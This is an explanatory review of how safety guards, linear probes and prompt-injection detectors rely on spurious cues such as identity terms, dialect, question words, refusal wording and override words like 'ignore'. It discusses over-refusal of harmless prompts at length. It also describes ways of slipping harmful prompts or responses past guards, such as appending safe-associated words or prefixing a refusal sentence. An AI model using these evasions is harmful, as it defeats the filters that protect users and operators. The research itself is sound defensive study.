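# Spurious feature reliance in fine-tuned safety and refusal classifiers

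## What is a spurious feature, and how can a safety classifier learn one?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Companies use these classifiers to block dangerous requests before they reach a chat model and dangerous answers before they reach a user. To build one, developers collect prompts, label each one, and train a model to predict the labels. They want the model to detect harmful intent, but it can lower its training error by using any property of the text that correlates with the labels, such as a word, sentence form or formatting habit that happens to be more common among the harmful examples.

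Researchers call this shortcut learning, and documented it in other fields before they looked for it in safety. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differed between hospitals.

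### The systems and their training

A *guard model* is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Its developers typically start from a pretrained language model and fine-tune it (train it further) to label text correctly, often with a written safety policy as part of the input. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists guards with training sets ranging from 10,500 samples (ShieldGemma, 2024) to 2.8 million (YuFeng-XGuard, 2026). *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million human-annotated and machine-generated samples, with voting among other Qwen models used to assign the labels that people had not supplied.

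*Refusal fine-tuning* puts the sorting into the chat model itself. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually also on harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, so that it stays useful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to minimise as, in words:

α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

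In the plain supervised version, the loss is high when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and at α = 1 the harmless examples have no weight. Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal* in a chat model, and the equivalent error in a guard model or probe is called a *false positive*.

A *linear probe* is a much smaller classifier. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The developer records the activations at one layer for a set of labelled prompts and fits one weight per number, leaving the language model unchanged. The probe's score is w · x + b, a weighted sum of the activations x plus a constant, and prompts that score above a threshold count as harmful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos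 (2026) fitted probes with 3,584 to 5,120 weights to at most 450 prompts. With so many more weights than prompts, many different weightings will fit the training labels, and the fitted one is not guaranteed to track intent. Probes began as a diagnostic technique, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into safety monitors. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses them to score a model's output for harm while the model is still producing it.

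### Cue and intent

The *intended feature* is the property that developers want the classifier to detect, such as harmful intent. A *spurious feature* (also *shortcut* or *cue*) is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the input harmful or harmless. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) count a word as spurious if it can easily be replaced without changing what the query is about. By this criterion, an opening word such as "What" or "Share" is spurious, and a content word such as "crime" is not. The distinction is not always this clear. "Bomb" is a content word and real evidence of a dangerous topic, but a classifier that flags every question about bath bombs has not learned the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as the intended solution depends on who is judging.

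Suppose, for an invented example, that the cue is the phrase "step by step" and that it goes with the harmful label. Crossing cue with intent gives four kinds of prompt:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue present** | "Explain step by step how to burgle my neighbour's flat." Cue and intent agree. | "Explain step by step how to repot a fern." **Conflict case.** |
| **Cue absent** | "How do I burgle my neighbour's flat?" **Conflict case.** | "How often does a fern need water?" Cue and intent agree. |

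A *conflict case* is a test input for which the spurious feature and the intended feature predict different labels. Only conflict cases can show which of the two a classifier relies on, because on other inputs both features predict the same label.

Correlations of this kind get into training data even when people build it carefully. Most of the content in harmful requests is harmless. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, and the refusal ends up paired with the polite opening and the making of a video as well as with the fraud. Synthetic data adds its own correlations. To get varied prompts about explosives, the Qwen Team told a language model to include words such as "TNT" and "black powder", which ties those words to the unsafe label unless the safe prompts contain them about as often. The team also generated safe and unsafe prompts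 in pairs of similar form ("How to make a bomb", "How to make a cake") so that the verb would not predict the label. Geirhos and colleagues point out that systematic biases persist in very large datasets, so more data alone does not remove the problem.

### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a training set has 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, and the phrase "step by step" appears in 475 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless ones. A classifier that flags every prompt with the phrase and ignores everything else gets 950 prompts right, for a training accuracy of 95%. It gets only the 50 conflict cases wrong, which are the 25 harmful prompts without the phrase and the 25 harmless prompts with it.

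If the classifier is then deployed to users who write "step by step" as often when they ask about ferns as when they ask about burglary, agreement between phrase and label falls to 50%, and so does accuracy. The classifier has not changed. It is still right on every prompt where phrase and intent agree and wrong on every prompt where they conflict, so its accuracy equals the share of prompts on which they agree.

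Accuracy is a coarse measure, and most papers report others. *Recall* is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags. *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is chance. The table below gives these measures for the phrase-spotting classifier, and its last column shows the more realistic case in which only 1% of prompts are harmful.

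| | Training, 95% agreement | In use, 50% agreement | In use, 50% agreement, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 95% | 50% | 1% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision depends on how rare harmful examples are, so it is hard to compare across test sets. AUC depends only on how the classifier orders examples by score, so a classifier can have a good AUC and still have a badly placed threshold.

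If the training labels were perfect, a classifier that judged intent perfectly would get the 50 conflict cases right and beat the phrase-spotter by five points. But labels can be wrong. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely studied open guard model, checked 500 of the machine-made labels behind its training set and found that those on prompt harm agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. On labels of that quality, a classifier that judged every prompt exactly as the annotators did would score about 92%, and a cue that matched 95% of the labels would outscore it. If the cue matched every label, the training data would contain no evidence against it.

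### Why held-out tests miss the fault, and what finds it

The standard check is to set aside some of the labelled prompts at random, train on the rest, and test on the part set aside. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but not one that relies on the phrase "step by step", because the held-out prompts come from the same collection and the phrase matches the label in about 95% of those too.

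Geirhos and colleagues show the effect with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when they moved the shapes around, its accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned to use location and ignore shape. Testing it on more pictures with the original arrangement would not have revealed this, no matter how many were used.

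Careful human labelling does not help either if the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge every item in WildGuard's test set, but they drew the items from the same synthetic data as much of the training set. They also tested on ten public benchmarks, which is a stronger check. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short word sequences. The probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts, and the naive Bayes classifier scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test, mostly above 95%. A probe may well do more than count words, but a high score on a test that word counts can nearly solve is not evidence that it does.

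One way to detect reliance on a spurious feature is to add the suspected feature to a prompt or remove it, without changing the intent, and see whether the label flips. Wang and colleagues did this in two steps. They first had a language model make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. If sentence form is the cue, these are conflict cases. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of them correctly and labeled the rest malicious. The researchers then had the harmless prompts reworded to change their form but keep their meaning. On the two datasets they report, accuracy rose from 21–37% back to 83–100%. The rewording is the evidence for the cue, because it left the intent unchanged. However, a free paraphrase changes many things at once, so the result implicates phrasing in general rather than any single word. This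 kind of test can also find only the cues that someone thought to vary.

The alternative is to change the data source, which requires no such guess. In a *leave-one-dataset-out test*, the researcher trains on all source datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this test to probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. The AUC was 0.997 on ordinary held-out prompts but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label.

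Accuracy on an all-malicious dataset is just recall, and on an all-benign one it is 1 minus the false positive rate. Wang and colleagues report that probes with near-perfect held-out accuracy got between 0% and 43% right on two unseen malicious datasets. These scores are a serious failure for anyone relying on the probes, but a score of 0% only means that every harmful prompt fell below the threshold. The probe might still have ranked the harmful prompts above most harmless ones. Fomin's drop in AUC is smaller but harder to explain this way, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. A new source can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, for instance because it contains a kind of attack absent from training.

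### Three claims that are easy to confuse

That the data contain a correlation is a claim about the data alone, and one can check it by counting. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, did so for guard models with a measure called local mutual information. For a word w and a label y it is

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

which is large when the word is common among prompts with that label and also makes the label more likely than it was. In the invented training set, "step by step" and "harmful" get 0.475 × ln(0.95 / 0.5), or about 0.30. A word with no bearing on the label gets 0. But the phrase would score 0.30 even if nobody ever trained a classifier on the data.

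An intervention is needed to support the claim that a model uses the correlation. Tasawong and colleagues appended words associated with the safe label to harmful prompts and counted how many more prompts the guards let through than when the added words were random. A drop in performance on new data is weaker evidence. Fomin identified 14 internal features that looked like dataset shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. He suggests that other features compensated, and he declines to claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on new data.

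The third claim is that the model uses the cue because the cue is simple. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Tasawong and colleagues use it to explain their results, and it may be the right explanation, but they varied only which words were present, not how simple the competing features were. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) is a survey mostly of models with under a billion parameters. It traces shortcuts to skewed training data, the pretrained model and the fine-tuning process, and lists simplicity bias only under fine-tuning. The model might instead rely on the cue because noisy labels make it more reliable than intent, as in the 95% example. Or the reason might be the cue's *extractability*, how easily a feature can be read out of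 a pretrained model's representations, which need not match how simple it looks in the text. To separate the effect of simplicity from that of reliability, an experimenter would have to hold the agreement between cue and label fixed and vary how simple the cue is.

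## Which words and phrasings do content guards mistake for harm or safety?

Researchers found spurious features in classifiers that detect abusive social media posts before they looked for them in guard models. The best documented were the names of minority groups and the vocabulary and grammar of African American English, and both still affect newer systems.

### Identity terms and dialect

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. About 8% of the posts were labeled as hate. People there often mention Muslims or gay people to attack them, so words like "muslim" and "homosexual" predict the label. The researchers took 25 identity terms from the words that a simple word-counting classifier weighted most heavily, and collected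 12,500 New York Times articles containing them. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. BERT, a small pretrained language model fine-tuned on the Gab posts, flagged about 22% of the articles as hate speech.

News articles differ from Gab posts in many ways, so this alone does not show that the identity terms caused the false flags. But when the researchers deleted the terms from the training and test texts, the share of articles flagged fell to about 10%. Recall on hateful Gab posts also fell, from 66.8% to 60.1%, because the terms had helped the classifier find real hate speech, which usually names the group it attacks.

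*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly three features correlated with the toxic label in a dataset of 86,000 tweets, and how often a classifier trained on that dataset flagged harmless tweets with each feature. Neutral mentions of a minority had a correlation of only 0.04, and the classifier flagged 10% of the harmless tweets that contained one. Swear words had a correlation of 0.67, and it flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained one. African American English had a correlation of 0.41, and it flagged 17% of the harmless tweets written in it. In a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race, the classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. That set had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally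 often.

Dialect is a harder case than identity terms because the labels may be wrong. The annotators saw each tweet without its context, and Zhou and colleagues found many annotation errors in the test set. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, a classifier that makes the same mistake will score well against their labels. This may be why relabelling tweets reduced dialect bias more than any of the automatic debiasing methods the team tried.

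In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) isolated the effect of identity terms more cleanly than earlier work. They filled each of 333 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn, so that the versions of a sentence differed only in the group named. They tested five systems, including Google's Perspective API and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model. On average, all five gave higher hate scores when the sentence named gay people, black people or Muslims, and lower scores when it named women or disabled people. The larger Llama Guard had less of this bias than the smaller one. The largest shift, 33.9 percentage points for black people, came from the detector that Zhou and colleagues had trained to reduce bias.

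The bias also leads to missed hate speech. In a second set of more realistic posts, the same detector caught 97% of the hateful posts about Muslims but only 23% of those about disabled people. The larger Llama Guard caught 99% and 93% of these, but only 79% of those about immigrants. Jin and colleagues also found that older detectors often misclassified harmless posts expressing negative emotions, such as sadness about racism. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, classified only 32% of these posts correctly, while the larger Llama Guard classified 94% correctly. The emotion results are weaker evidence than the template results, because sad and cheerful posts differ in more than emotion.

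Some reward models and image-generator safety filters also respond differently to dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training, on paired texts in African American and mainstream English. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the African American versions. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited the safety filters on image generators across five English dialects. One text filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often when they were in Chicano English. The researchers also tested typos that changed the text by a similar amount and concluded that unfamiliar spelling alone did not explain the effect. However, Indian English produced almost no gap, and another filter caught slightly fewer toxic prompts in dialect.

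*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that chat models refused more requests from users who said they were Black, but gave less cautious answers to users who wrote in dialect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that chat models were overly cautious with harmless prompts about prominent identity groups, but gave weaker protection against attacks on disabled people.

### Question words as a sign of safety

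A guard's training data contain many thousands of different words, and nobody can guess in advance which ones will matter. Tasawong and colleagues therefore ranked the words by local mutual information (LMI), the measure introduced above. To see how it ranks common and rare words, suppose that half of 1,000 prompts are safe, and that "what" appears in 200 of the safe prompts and 50 of the harmful ones. The label is then safe in 80% of the prompts with the word, and

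LMI("what", safe) = 0.2 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.094

For the harmful label, the same word gets 0.05 × ln(0.2 / 0.5), or about −0.046, which is negative because the word makes this label less likely. A rare word that appears in five safe prompts and no harmful ones gets 0.005 × ln(1 / 0.5), or about 0.003, for the safe label. Although it predicts safety perfectly, it ranks far below "what" because it is so rare. This makes LMI a reasonable way to look for shortcuts, since a rare word can do little to lower a classifier's training error.

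In WildGuard's training data, the five strongest signs of safety were the question mark and the words "I", "what", "how" and "can". Safe prompts were typically questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands that began with verbs such as "write" or "create". Neither form has much to do with harm, since people can ask how to hurt someone or tell a chat model to write a birthday poem.

To test whether guards use these words, Tasawong and colleagues took the 100 words with the highest scores for each label. They combined between 1 and 100 of the harmful-associated words at random and gave the strings to WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard from Nvidia. Both guards generally flagged more of these strings as the number of words grew, compared with strings of random words. The researchers counted every flag as an error because a random string of words contains no request. This is debatable, since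 a random string of alarming words is unlike anything in ordinary use and has no obviously correct label.

The opposite test, appending safe-associated words to harmful prompts, is closer to real use. It used 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. NemoGuard's recall on this benchmark was 94.2%, which implies about 40 misses without the added words. With them, it missed 135, or 20% of the prompts. WildGuard's misses rose from about 5 to 20, or 3%. Safe-associated words had a larger effect than random ones on both guards, but even a long string of them left WildGuard's verdict unchanged on nearly all the harmful prompts.

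NemoGuard's larger effect is surprising because safe-associated words are a much weaker sign of safety in its training data than in WildGuard's. They make up 28.8% of the average safe prompt and 24.8% of the average harmful one in NemoGuard's data, compared with 33.0% and 9.6% in WildGuard's. Tasawong and colleagues note that WildGuard gives extreme scores whether it is right or wrong, which may explain the result. An added word might lower such a score considerably without taking it below the threshold, and that drop would not show up in a count of changed verdicts.

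### Six guards on six benchmarks

If guards rely on keywords, they should do worse on prompts whose keywords differ from those in training. Tasawong and colleagues tested six guards on six benchmarks. Average recall ranged from 66.2% for Google's ShieldGemma to 93.6% for WildGuard, and average precision from 61.3% for Aegis-Defensive, another Nvidia guard, to 82.9% for Llama Guard 3. They also compared WildGuard's results with the share of each prompt's words that came from the guard's two keyword lists. The table shows their figures, with the safe-associated share first in the last two columns.

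| Benchmark | WildGuard recall | WildGuard precision | Precision of the other five guards | Keywords in safe prompts (safe / harmful) | Keywords in harmful prompts (safe / harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WildGuard training data* | – | – | – | 33.0% / 16.5% | 9.6% / 34.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 85.1% | 92.6% | 79.1–94.3% | 17.5% / 27.6% | 10.6% / 34.7% |
| OR-Bench | 99.2% | 39.9% | 38.6–72.5% | 14.6% / 29.8% | 18.4% / 28.3% |
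| OpenAI Moderation | 95.8% | 58.2% | 52.5–85.1% | 7.3% / 26.3% | 7.4% / 24.7% |
| ToxicChat | 91.2% | 57.4% | 56.5–82.6% | 10.7% / 23.8% | 8.5% / 30.5% |
| XSTest | 91.5% | 98.4% | 70.1–95.7% | 29.4% / 13.2% | 36.2% / 13.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 99.0% | 68.8% | 71.1–84.3% | 3.7% / 31.2% | 2.5% / 34.3% |

WildGuard's precision is highest on XSTest, the only benchmark whose safe prompts resemble the safe prompts WildGuard was trained on. In the other five benchmarks, the safe prompts contain more words associated with harm than with safety, and WildGuard's precision is below 70% on four of them. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that WildGuard wrongly rejects safe prompts when their keywords are unlike those in its training data. The ranking of the six guards gives this some support, since WildGuard has the highest precision on XSTest and the lowest on JailbreakBench, whose safe prompts have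 the fewest words associated with safety.

The pattern is weaker than it looks. Across the six benchmarks, the correlation between WildGuard's precision and the safe-associated share of safe prompts is about 0.62, but with only six points, a correlation below about 0.81 is not significant at the 5% level. Without XSTest, the correlation drops to about 0.2. There is no pattern for recall. WildGuard's recall is lowest on its own test set, even though the keywords of harmful prompts there match the training data almost exactly. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this low recall to the set's adversarial prompts.

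The benchmarks also differ in topic, difficulty and the proportion of harmful prompts, and that proportion directly affects precision. Five of the six guards have their lowest precision on OR-Bench, even though the guards had different training sets. Because OR-Bench is designed to test for over-refusal, the difficulty of its safe prompts is a more likely cause than any one guard's keywords. NemoGuard's results support this explanation. OR-Bench's safe prompts have keyword shares similar to those of NemoGuard's safe training prompts, with 26.1% safe-associated and 15.8% harmful-associated words, yet its precision there is only 46.1%.

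The harmful prompts in XSTest are the best conflict cases in the table. They contain more safe-associated words than the safe prompts do, so a guard that only detected WildGuard's keywords would let most of them through. WildGuard catches 91.5% of them, so it must also be using other features, probably ones closer to the intended feature. Keywords clearly shift both guards' verdicts, but the study's suggestion that a guard may behave much like a keyword detector is too strong for WildGuard.

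Models do not use every surface pattern that correlates with the labels in their training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched text datasets for such patterns, edited each one out of the text while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on 6. On a sentiment task, they found patterns that correlated with the label but no sign that the models used them.

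Guards also change their labels when a text is paraphrased without changing its meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often this happened with six guards. Depending on the guard, the label changed for between 36% and 75% of texts it had confidently scored as unsafe, compared with fewer than 1% of those it had confidently scored as safe. Several of the high figures are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the unsafe groups were small and the exact rates are imprecise.

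### Refusal wording in responses

Many guards also check the chat model's answer. In the training data for this task, refusal wording is a more reliable cue than any keyword in the prompts. Developers need both harmless and harmful answers to dangerous requests. They often get the harmless ones from a safety-trained chat model, which mostly refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without that training. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models as judges of safety, notes that apologies should therefore correlate strongly with safety, and includes them among the cues it tests.

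In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels in two guard training sets. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labelled unharmful. A classifier that labelled every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would get 89% of these responses right. If refusal is treated as a single word, its local mutual information (LMI) with the unharmful label is about 0.25. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled harmful.

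Most of these labels are presumably correct, because a plain refusal is harmless. But a response can open with a refusal and then give the dangerous instructions, and WildGuardMix has no examples of this for a guard to learn from. Feng and colleagues built such conflict cases by inserting a refusal sentence into 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, leaving the rest of each response unchanged. They tried three sentences, one at a time, based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix, and counted a response as flipped if at least one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

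Adding any sentence might change a guard's classification, so the researchers repeated the test with three control sentences. One said that the requested information would follow, one said that the topic involved safety considerations, and one stated an unrelated fact about geography. The second control tests whether mentioning safety has the same effect as a refusal. The table shows the results for sentences placed at the start of the response.

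| Guard | Training data | Recall on unchanged responses | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not disclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not disclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
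| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Not disclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Not disclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The flip rates are shares of all harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed before the insertion, which could not flip. WildGuard caught 67.4% before the insertion, so a flip rate of 37.7% means it lost more than half of its correct detections. It lost almost none with the controls. For the two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, the refusal sentences caused only slightly more flips than the controls, so most of their flips probably have nothing to do with refusal.

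Refusal sentences also have this effect in the middle or at the end of a response. On WildGuardTest, placing them there flipped WildGuard's verdict on about 19% of the harmful responses. On the Aegis2 test set, the rate was 55% to 59% whether they came at the start, middle or end. The reported controls cover only the start, so it is less clear how much of the effect in the other positions is specific to refusals.

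Feng and colleagues also cut two of the refusal sentences into shorter pieces and tested these on WildGuard. A fragment that expressed no refusal flipped nothing. As the pieces got closer to a complete refusal, the flip rate rose from 4.6% to 21.4% for one sentence and from 7.1% to 37.7% for the other. They take this as evidence that the guard responds to how completely the text expresses a refusal, not just to the number of suspicious words. But longer pieces also match common training sentences more closely, which would produce the same gradient. Three more refusals, each complete but worded differently, help separate the two explanations. One was a near copy of the strongest sentence and flipped 37.7% of the responses, while the other two flipped 15.0% and 7.1%. Both explanations are therefore partly right for WildGuard. It responds to refusals in general, but much more strongly to wording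 that was common in its training data.

Mistaking the altered response for a refusal can explain only some of the flipped harm labels. WildGuard outputs a separate label for refusals, and in 61.6% of the cases where a sentence flipped the harm label, the refusal label flipped too. In the rest, WildGuard still classified the response as complying with the request but no longer as harmful. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the two labels flipped together in only 18.6% of cases.

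These insertions show that individual guards use refusal wording, because nothing else in the response changed, but they do not show why the guards do so. The guards trained on the two audited datasets have some of the highest flip rates and those trained on Aegis2-derived data have the lowest, as expected if the imbalance in the data were the cause. However, the guards also differ in their underlying language model, size and amount of training data, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. Its two sizes have different flip rates despite sharing a training set, so the data cannot be the only factor. Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard-8B have flip rates close to those of the Aegis2 guards, but their developers have not disclosed what was in the training data. Isolating the cause would require fine-tuning the same model on two versions of a dataset that differ only in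 how refusals are labelled or distributed. Feng and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their comparison only as consistent with the data explanation. They did lower the flip rates without retraining, by switching off a small set of internal components.

It is also uncertain what in Aegis2 would have protected its guards. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that, besides refusing directly, offer other help, explain the dangers or steer the conversation elsewhere. None of these is a refusal followed by harmful content, and Feng and colleagues do not report how many refusals of that kind Aegis2 contains. If the added responses did help, they probably did so by making refusal wording less common in safe answers, so that a guard had to learn other signs of safety as well.

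## What do prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors learn instead of malicious intent?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its developer's or user's instructions. The attacker may type the injected instructions into a chat or hide them in an email, web page or other document.

Many prompt-injection detectors also cover jailbreaks, prompts written to get a chat model past its safety training. Like a content guard, a detector typically screens a text before the model reads it, but the feature it is meant to detect is harder to identify from the words alone. "Forward this to Anna" is an ordinary request when a user types it, but an attack when it sits in an email that the user asked the model to summarise. The detector should therefore take into account where an instruction comes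 from, which makes it harder to say when position is a spurious feature.

### Words that are common in attacks

Many attacks tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, so the word "ignore" predicts the attack label. To test whether detectors rely on such words, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain them. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless prompts and again in a collection of attacks, and took the difference:

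Δr(w) = (rank of w in harmless prompts) − (rank of w in attacks)

The researchers listed words by how much higher they ranked in frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts. If "ignore" were the 3,000th most common word in the harmless prompts and the 40th in the attacks, the difference of 2,960 would put it near the top of the list. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and three people with security expertise then removed words with no particular link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote three sets of 113 harmless prompts, containing one, two and three of the remaining words respectively, and the researchers checked them by hand. In one example of a false alarm, a user asks whether to ignore a warning in their code, and ProtectAI's detector labels the question an attack.

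The table gives false positive rates on NotInject by number of trigger words, calculated from Li and Liu's reported accuracies. It also shows false positives on WildGuard's harmless prompts, which were not designed around trigger words, and the share of attacks caught on two benchmarks.

| System | One word | Two words | Three words | WildGuard harmless prompts | Attacks caught, PINT | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
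|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 24.8% | 88.5% | 8.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 17.4% | 96.4% | 12.0% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 92.9% | 96.5% | 49.0% | 98.3% | 84.7% |
| FMOPS | 94.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 49.1% | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 16.9% | 39.7% |
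| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 15.8% | 92.2% | 66.0% |

Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. This makes it misleading to describe ProtectAI's overall accuracy of 57% as close to random guessing, as Li and Liu do. Llama Guard 3, a content guard, scores close to 100% but misses most actual injections.

Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 100% of NotInject prompts, but it also flagged 93% of WildGuard prompts, so its NotInject result is almost no evidence of reliance on trigger words. The Deepset and FMOPS results are better evidence, since both detectors flagged about half of the WildGuard prompts but about 95% of the NotInject prompts. ProtectAI's detector did no worse on NotInject prompts with one trigger word than on WildGuard prompts, but about twice as badly on those with two or three.

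The number of words may not explain the rise from one word to three, because the three sets of prompts also differ in subject. Technical questions make up 16 of the 113 one-word prompts and 41 of the three-word prompts, while everyday queries fall from 58 to 19. A detector that tended to flag technical language would show the same rise.

Removing the words again is a better test. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for the 113 three-word prompts on five detectors, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

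| Detector | False positives with trigger words | False positives after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false positives, almost none of Deepset's, and nearly all of Prompt Guard 2's, which fell from 13 prompts to 2 when the words were removed. Li and colleagues say that removing the words left the meaning unchanged, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o-mini had written each sentence around them. They also planned a cleaner test, which would compare the effect of adding a trigger such as "sudo" or "override" to a harmless prompt with the effect of adding a technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. They report that the technical terms did not raise refusals but give no figures.

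Their headline claim, that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, does not follow from these results. The largest increase they report, from 9.1% to 58.5% for Lakera Guard, is between two different sets of prompts, and each prompt in the second set contains three trigger words. Removing the trigger words from otherwise unchanged prompts lowered the rate by 10.9 points.

The two studies suggest that Meta's detector improved, since its first version flagged all of the three-word prompts and its second flagged 11.5%. Lakera Guard seems to have got worse, with its flag rate on the same prompts rising from 20.4% to 58.5%. It is a closed commercial service, so its model or threshold may have changed between the tests.

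Li and colleagues also tested chat models fine-tuned to resist injection, asking each one whether a prompt was an injection. On the trigger prompts, Llama 3 answered yes 7.1% of the time before this training and 12.4% or 15.9% after it, depending on the method. Mistral's rate rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with one method and fell to zero with the other. These changes amount to only 3 to 14 of the 113 prompts. The test also measured how the models classify prompts when asked, which may differ from how they respond to the same prompts in use.

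Li and Liu found that a small change in training data can raise a detector's false positives. They trained a detector on about 77,000 examples, then added 435 generated attacks in formats such as CSV and XML, which were rare in the original data. The share of attacks it caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but its false positive rate on the harmless prompts in NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. The architecture stayed the same, and the added attacks made up less than 1% of the training examples. To find the words the detector had learned to associate with attacks, they tested each entry in its vocabulary separately and listed those it classified as attacks. They then used the list to retrain it.

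A detector that relies on attack vocabulary should also miss attacks that lack it. ProtectAI's detector caught 88.5% of the injections in PINT but 8.7% of those in BIPIA, which places instructions inside emails, tables and code. Fomin similarly found that the detector caught 8.0% of the attacks in three datasets of hidden instructions, including BIPIA, but 73.6% of jailbreaks and all attempts to extract a password. The pattern fits reliance on override phrases, although a detector trained mainly on direct attacks might miss hidden ones for other reasons.

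### Harmless text about security

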